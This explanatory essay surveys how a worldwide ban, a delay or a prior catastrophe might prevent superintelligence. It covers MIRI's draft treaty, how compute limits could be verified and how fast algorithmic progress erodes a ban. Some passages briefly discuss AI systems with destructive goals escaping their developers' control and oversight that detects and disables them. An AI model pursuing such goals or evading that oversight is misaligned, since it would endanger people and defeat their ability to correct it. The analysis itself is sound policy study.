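# How humanity might avoid building superintelligence: a global ban, a delay until alignment is ready, or a catastrophe that comes first

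## The three futures and what each one assumes

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most researchers expect to come first, is AI that performs at about human level across all those tasks. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes that neither has an agreed threshold. Setting one is hard because current systems have uneven abilities. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that the best models are already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways but can still fall short on common sense. Such models are not superintelligent in the full sense, which requires surpassing humans at every cognitive task.

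Alignment means shaping an AI system's goals and behaviour so that it does not act against human interests, even in situations its training did not cover. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain why this is hard in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An automated training process sets a modern model's hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot adjust them by hand to install a particular goal. The institute regards a halt as the only acceptable policy, but this part of the account is generally accepted. Opinion divides over how dangerous the difficulty is. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of estimates of the chance that humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out, ranging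 from 0% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, for instance a tenth, but leaves recovery possible, so the survivors can go back to building AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues mention research firms that exist mainly or solely for that purpose, as well as established companies such as Meta and Alibaba. Larger training runs and better algorithms have kept making AI systems more capable, and AI now does part of the research itself. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's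 models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The figure is based on Anthropic's own version of a public capability index. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative.

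Competition is the other reason to expect superintelligence unless something intervenes. A developer that stops alone mostly gives the lead to a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. None of this makes the outcome certain. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks superintelligence is very close but insists that "this path is not inevitable".

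### Ban, delay and self-destruction

A ban is an enforced worldwide prohibition on building superintelligence, with no planned end. The states that could build the technology must agree to it, and the others must at least acquiesce. Because a secret project could undo the ban, inspectors must be able to detect one, and somebody must be able and willing to stop it. The ban must also be permanent, since one that lapses after forty years is a long postponement, whatever its founders intended. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, look for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, and infer that it would have to be an equilibrium, roughly an arrangement that no party gains by leaving.

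The case for a ban assumes more than that a ban could work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyzes the best-known version, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One premise is that superintelligence can be reached with current techniques and that no barrier prevents it. A decision to stop by treaty requires two more: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must enact it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those two far less fully. Someone can accept everything they say about the danger and still prefer another remedy or a later date.

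A delay is a worldwide halt meant to end once stated safety conditions are met. It needs the same agreement, detection and enforcement as a ban, but only for as long as the safety work takes. Unlike a ban, it also assumes that people can solve the alignment problem in the time available and recognise a solution when they have one. If governments lift the halt because of a method that only appears to work, the delay will have done little more than postpone the disaster.

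A delay therefore ends with superintelligence being built. Many proposals that sound like bans are delays. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would halt development, potentially for decades, until superintelligence can be built safely. The statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 calls for a prohibition that lasts only until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Public support is a separate condition, and some people would give it weight even after the scientific work was done. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström favours a moratorium and would not let companies go ahead just because alignment was solved. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026) he also raises the concentration of power, the meaning of life when machines can do everything, and people's right not to have their lives uprooted without consent. A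 delay becomes a ban in practice if the conditions are never met and the halt holds, but the race resumes if governments lose patience.

Self-destruction is the future in which a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster ends the effort to build superintelligence. It is included because it would prevent superintelligence, as a ban would, though nobody proposes it as a policy. It assumes a disaster that happens before anyone has built superintelligence and is severe enough to stop the work for good. Extinction would do that, but a global catastrophe short of extinction might only interrupt the work. Some disasters are hard to classify because AI could help cause them. Cappelen and colleagues consider an already formidable terrorist group that a fairly weak AI system makes slightly more formidable, enough for the group to threaten humanity. They leave open whether to classify its attack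 under AI or terrorism, but nobody in the example has built a superintelligence.

### Other ways of dividing the future

Most writers on the subject have asked a related question, how humanity might survive AI, and they divide the possibilities differently. Häggström lists three: a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower humanity, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or people halt the race, either indefinitely or until they have guarantees of safety. The third includes both a ban and a delay. He does not claim that the list is complete, and suggests that a pandemic or another catastrophe unrelated to AI might be a fourth category, though it would prevent an AI apocalypse only because civilisation had already ended.

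Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The four work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. In this scheme, a delay is a cultural plateau that people later end on purpose, after which survival depends on the alignment and oversight layers.

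The arithmetic is a chain of multiplications. Take the chance that the technical plateau fails, multiply it by the chance that the ban fails given that first failure, and continue through alignment and oversight. If each layer works half the time, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer one chance in ten gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work out several such profiles:

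| Profile | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The table's inputs are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show how quickly moderate disagreements compound. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34.39% for the pessimist, roughly a threefold difference.) Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below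 5%, they must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than three times in four.

Each entry in the ban column is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so it should describe a world in which the science turned out to be feasible, where the temptation to cheat is strongest. A successful ban also requires agreement, detection, enforcement and permanence, and the chance of achieving all four is lower than the chance of achieving any one. To reach the moderate optimist's 50%, each would need a chance of about 84%, given the ones before it (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). Still, a better ban would lower the chance of destruction under any profile. If the pessimist raised the ban entry from 10% to 50%, the chance of destruction would fall from 66% to 36%.

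Cappelen and colleagues leave catastrophes from other causes out of the table, noting that readers could subtract them from the total. They also define survival more loosely than the absence of existential catastrophe. They count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive, but they count a world in which AI systems hold political control and let people live largely as they like as survival.

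Both schemes include two ways to avoid superintelligence without a halt or a disaster. A technical obstacle would prevent superintelligence without anyone deciding against it. Some critics argue that making language models larger cannot give them the ability to plan, so AGI will require a new architecture. Others point to a shortage of human-written data and to models that degrade when they train on machine-written text. The concept of superintelligence is also in doubt, because intelligence may be a set of abilities with no common scale, in which case "more intelligent than humans overall" has no clear meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that a mind with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

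Cappelen and colleagues are not convinced that a technical plateau would protect humanity. AI that helps to improve AI could speed its own progress, and millions of human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons might be dangerous enough without superintelligence. They add that a lack of data or suitable architectures may slow progress for a few decades but matter little over millennia. Häggström takes a plateau somewhat more seriously, since every exponential curve eventually flattens, but sees no strong reason to expect one soon. The Indian Express reports that METR did not see significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic. This latest evidence tends to support Häggström on timing, but it covers only the near future at one company and doesn't rule out a later plateau.

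Humanity could also survive if superintelligence is built and alignment turns out to be unexpectedly easy. Bare survival would require only a system that left people alone, such as one that worked only on pure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because capable systems would compete with people for energy and computing power, and companies would replace an indifferent system with one they could put to work. Häggström considers easy alignment more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because everyone may be confused about such a difficult question. He more or less admits that this is an argument from ignorance, so it would be an odd basis for a plan.

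These futures can also be mixed. Häggström imagines an obstacle that postpones superintelligence until 2070, while researchers use those decades to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. The obstacle would have the same effect as a planned delay, without a treaty.

### How much time there may be

The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) distinguishes two events. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and is closer to superintelligence. They give it a 35–65% chance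 of arriving before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the first event only even odds of happening before 2029.

METR's report changed the forecasters' views the most. They infer from it that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extrapolations then place the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company, and the forecasters warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the dates are not evidence that there will be no ban or delay.

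Other close observers expect automated AI research a little later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

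Some experts expect slower and more limited progress. Amadori and colleagues group them under a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many of the tasks people do now, perhaps nearly all, without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. The disagreement matters a great deal for self-destruction, because a disaster would have to strike within a year or two to come before superintelligence on the fast forecast, but would have far longer if progress is slow.

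Recent experience is evidence against the slower forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and people who are good at predicting the next model may not be good at predicting the date of AGI.

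## What a ban would forbid and how it would be checked

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that is the most detailed design so far for the rules, inspections and enforcement that a ban and a delay share. The draft borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its numbers are best guesses, and the team expects them to change with further study and negotiation.

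### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the detailed rules up to date, but either country could veto its decisions. MIRI's team chose this narrow leadership because no agreement could work without both countries and two governments can change a rule faster than a conference of nearly two hundred.

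The central rule would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, and could use only methods on an official list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty, because developers have already published many of these models' weights and cannot recall them.

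The main limit on training computation is low compared with what existing models have used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, to leave a margin in case better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation.

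Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running the models they already have. This made more sense in August 2025, when, according to the draft's commentary, existing systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that today's systems can. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems exist, an agreement has to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring. A treaty signed now would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

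Limits on training would achieve little if nobody knew where the computers were. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA. Any group of chips with more power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can enter. The rule also covers chips in different places linked by fast connections. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Officials would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

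Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover improved training methods for general-purpose AI, techniques for training one model across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to plausibly track. They concede that a few people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Checking research restrictions has only recently received separate treatment, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which calls for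 more detailed proposals.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any signatory could sabotage the offending project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other signatories would promise not to retaliate. These measures could also be used against countries that had never signed. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, though such attacks risk starting a war. A country could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

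The procedure for surprise inspections has a serious gap. Each country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year, but only after the Executive Council had agreed unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each run its own intelligence effort against the other. A refusal would also be informative, since Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025, a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND).

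### How far sixteen chips could get

The 16-chip limit makes more sense alongside the training limits. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that half of this is useful work, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose also that the chips run day and night without breaking down. Then:

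- 16 × 5 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
- 10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
- 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Someone with the largest cluster that can legally stay outside a declared site would thus need two weeks to pass the level that requires permission, but four years to train a prohibited model. Scher and colleagues get half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Their figures better indicate what a determined violator could do, since the draft would count every 8-bit operation towards the limit.

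The limit on further training of older models is easier to break. At 10^23 FLOP, it is ten times lower, so the same sixteen chips would reach it in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. The violator would also start from a capable published model.

Larger clusters are much faster. The table uses the 16-bit assumptions above and includes the deadlines Scher and colleagues propose for authorities to register all clusters above each size, counted from the day the treaty takes effect.

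| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 14.5 days | 4 years | Year 2 |

Even with 8-bit numbers, which halve the length of a run, authorities would register the smallest clusters in each band just before they could complete a prohibited run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish before they were registered. A hidden cluster of 9,000 chips would need less than three days, but authorities would have until Day 10 to register it. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives every country 120 days to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them to declared sites. If the smallest clusters take two years to find, many countries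 would be in breach by the fifth month without having tried to cheat.

### What inspectors can check today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips known to inspectors, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight proposals and found that these focus more on monitoring known chips than on either of the other tasks. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

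Inspectors could start work at known data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Most of the other methods reviewed in that paper need years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

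Inspectors can count chips, but looking at a chip does not show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. If inspectors have no other way to tell, they can still have the power cut and check that it stays off, as the MIRI draft would require. At known sites, then, better verification technology would mainly allow useful AI services to keep running under a ban. This matters politically because it would be much harder to win support for a treaty that switched off every existing AI service.

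One promising method restricts the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to its weights, whereas a model that answers questions needs to send little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

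Other methods are further from being usable. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work that a data centre reports and compare the results, but they would need a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster for later checking. Chips could also report their own activity, but they would have to resist tampering by a government that owns them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate was published.

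An experiment from November 2026 suggests that electrical measurements might make some of this checking possible sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single NVIDIA chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran one, did other computing work or sat idle. Kimpson then fitted a detector to the permitted activities alone, so that anything unfamiliar would set it off. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training and sometimes did badly against unfamiliar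 disguises. In one study the detection rate dropped to 43%.

The result is encouraging but a long way from a working inspection system. The model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and ran on one chip, while frontier training uses thousands of linked chips. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any warning. False alarms could also be a problem. One alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

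Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. China's growing chip industry makes the supply chain less concentrated, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring feasible.

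Hidden chips are the weakest point. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster just below that size could exceed the main training limit in two or three days. Sales records help but are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch used public information and looked for large facilities, so intelligence agencies should do better. They would need to do much better to find a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, which is one twenty-thousandth of the world's stock. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

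Agencies looking for small clusters would have to rely heavily on information from people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on technology: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. These need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, which the main nuclear treaty does not. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence if research on the technical methods succeeds. But that conclusion applies to projects that use thousands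 of chips for several months, so it gives little reason to think states could verify a limit of sixteen chips.

Hidden chips would become less of a problem over time if new chips were controlled. A hidden stockpile could not grow, and AI chips usually last only a few years, so the search for them would matter most at the beginning. But better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful.

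On this evidence, governments could begin checking a ban on large training runs in known data centres almost immediately, as long as they were willing to switch off whatever they could not verify. They could also keep most new chips under control. They could not yet verify that no one anywhere is secretly running a few hundred chips, so the draft's 16-chip limit is better understood as a legal standard that authorities would enforce unevenly.

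### Where other proposals draw the line

Other advocates of a halt would draw the line elsewhere or enforce it differently. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would draw it at AGI, before superintelligence. He gives his reasons in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. Many of the harms he fears, such as mass unemployment, surveillance, and the concentration of economic and political power in a few companies, would come from AI that does exactly what its owners want. Safety features would not prevent these harms, because the uses that cause them are permitted and profitable.

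MIRI's main concern is a superintelligence that nobody controls, so in principle it would allow more capable AI than Aguirre would. In practice their limits are closer, because Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, since it might quickly produce a superintelligence. The difference would matter more once someone had solved alignment, which would remove the main reason for MIRI's halt but leave many of Aguirre's objections to AGI unanswered.

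Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, published another proposal with colleagues in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list the checks that each of the three plans includes:

| Measure | MIRI | Aguirre | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill-switches for chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for developers or users | No | Yes | Yes |
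| On-site inspectors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | No |
| Export controls on AI chips | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | Yes | No | No |

A "no" means only that the plan does not include the measure. The plan's supporters might well accept it. Aguirre and Miotti would license the people and companies that work with powerful AI, much as governments license banks or drug makers, while MIRI's draft depends more on physical control of the chips. Licensing would disrupt ordinary business less, but it works best on companies that want to obey the law. Aguirre's plan has no measure for finding hidden chips, so it would be the most exposed to a government that cheats. Miotti's plan would look for secret data centres from the air and through their electricity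 use, but these methods work poorly for small sites.

### The danger of abuse

The most common political objection to all such plans is that they would create a tyranny. To enforce a worldwide ban, somebody would need the power to enter any data centre, read any company's code and overrule any government, and it is hard to see who could restrain them. A more modest version is that each national government would gain new powers over computers and researchers within its borders, and the worst governments would use those powers against their critics.

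Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could be abused in this way, since it centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of treating deliberately pursuing superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Baker and colleagues, who do not propose a ban, also warn that verification could centralise information and power.

MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. A halt would give the world time to set up institutions that could prevent this. Most of the powers in the treaty also have precedents. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, restricts the publication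 of nuclear research and controls exports of sensitive technology. Aguirre also fears concentrated power, and adds that rival states might go to war to stop one country from gaining such an advantage.

The charge that the MIRI draft would create an unchecked world authority is only partly right. The Technical Body would have no army, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. But the vetoes protect only those two countries. Together they could amend the treaty, limit the world's production of AI chips and change the list of forbidden research, while other members could only make recommendations. India or France would have reason to see this as rule by two superpowers. The arrangement also depends on the two remaining rivals, because each is the main check on the other.

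The reply about concentrated power depends on a superintelligence obeying its owners, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone is on course to build one that would. Suppose there is an even chance that the owners will seize permanent control if alignment succeeds. Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance of success would then put the risk of that kind of tyranny at 5% (0.1 × 0.5), while someone who gives it a 90% chance would put the risk at 45%. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are optimistic about alignment, and they have the least reason to want a halt on MIRI's other grounds. For a pessimist, nearly all the danger in the present course comes from extinction, so the case for accepting the treaty's risks has to rest on that.

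The comparison also leaves out intermediate policies, such as letting companies continue development under much stricter government control. That might reduce the danger of a private seizure of power without requiring a worldwide inspection system, though it would not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence would escape its developers' control.

Baker and colleagues suggest three safeguards that could reduce the risk of abuse: several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, monitoring devices should reveal as little as possible about the work they check, and the whole system should apply only to large-scale computing. The last is probably the most important, and a strict ban would make it the hardest to keep. With a limit of 10,000 chips, inspectors would deal mainly with large companies and governments, but a limit of sixteen would also bring in universities and small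 businesses. If dangerous training ever became possible on home computers, a ban would require governments to monitor private households, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable and might not be feasible.

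## How long a ban could hold

The MIRI draft sets its limits as fixed numbers of FLOP, but the capability developers can get from a given number of FLOP keeps rising, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. This trend weakens a ban even if nobody cheats, because a model that once needed a prohibited training run eventually needs only a permitted one.

### Falling computing requirements

The draft treaty's outright prohibition starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^22 level below which nobody needs permission. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP when the treaty is signed will need only 10^22 after ln(100)/ln(g) years. Sixteen undeclared chips could then do in two weeks what would have taken them four years at signing.

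Estimates of g differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover mainly pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and measures capability by a combined benchmark score. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score at a record low cost. The median line gives 16x a year, and an average using the author's subjective weights gives 60x. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A critic commenting on the LessWrong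 version accepted 16x to 26x as a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but thought it overstated algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its statistical estimate more directly by looking for newer models that match older ones with less training compute. The 6x in the table is a middle value within Epoch's range.

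| Fall per year | Basis | Hundredfold fall (10^24 to 10^22) | 100,000-fold fall (10^27 to 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of MIRI's interval | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 6x | Middle value | 2.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 16x | MIRI's median | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 60x | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last column starts from a higher limit because MIRI's includes a safety margin. Aguirre and Miotti would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If danger begins there, a ban that controlled chips but not research could hold for between three and seventeen years before anyone could train a dangerous model without permission. That range assumes that a trend measured over a few years will continue across five orders of magnitude, and nobody can know whether it will.

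Cheaper hardware shortens these times for anyone limited by money. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year.

### Whether restricting research would help

The MIRI draft restricts research in order to slow the fall in the computing power needed to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but argue that without them, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to build it.

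Limiting the size of training runs might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more computing power in larger runs. Developers' computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress came from using the same ideas at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also credits the transformer with gains of 10x to 50x at large scale. A ban would stop runs from growing, which would mostly end this source of progress.

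Improvements in data quality may be harder to stop. Epoch suspects they account for most of the measured progress, and people could use existing models to write and filter training data, or even to do some of the forbidden research.

The legal restrictions would work mainly by taking away funding, jobs and the chance to publish. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law. The American record on secrecy is mixed. A 1946 law that makes nuclear weapons information secret by default is still in force, but the government stopped using arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography in 1996.

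Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of a research ban to future work, so the best available guide is arithmetic. If the restrictions stopped nine-tenths of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold fall would take ten times as long, which is 42 years at an original rate of 3x a year and 11 years at 60x. If they stopped only half, it would take about eight years at 3x and two at 60x. Even a ban that stopped nine-tenths of progress would therefore give governments only about one to four decades before they had to lower the limits again.

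### Advances that come without warning

Progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps that the averages don't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. One such advance would shrink a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold, so the draft's limits would still hold. A second soon afterward would leave a margin of only about twofold. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but only for thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the change. The authorities would also have to know about the advance, which its discoverers might keep secret.

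A method that needs very little computation would be a worse threat. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, so methods that are much more efficient must be possible. A small team might find one through brain-inspired AI or another approach that runs on ordinary computers. Controls on chips would be almost useless against it, and the authorities would have to rely on informants or luck. The chance of such a discovery in a given year is unknown, which makes this threat the hardest to include in a forecast.

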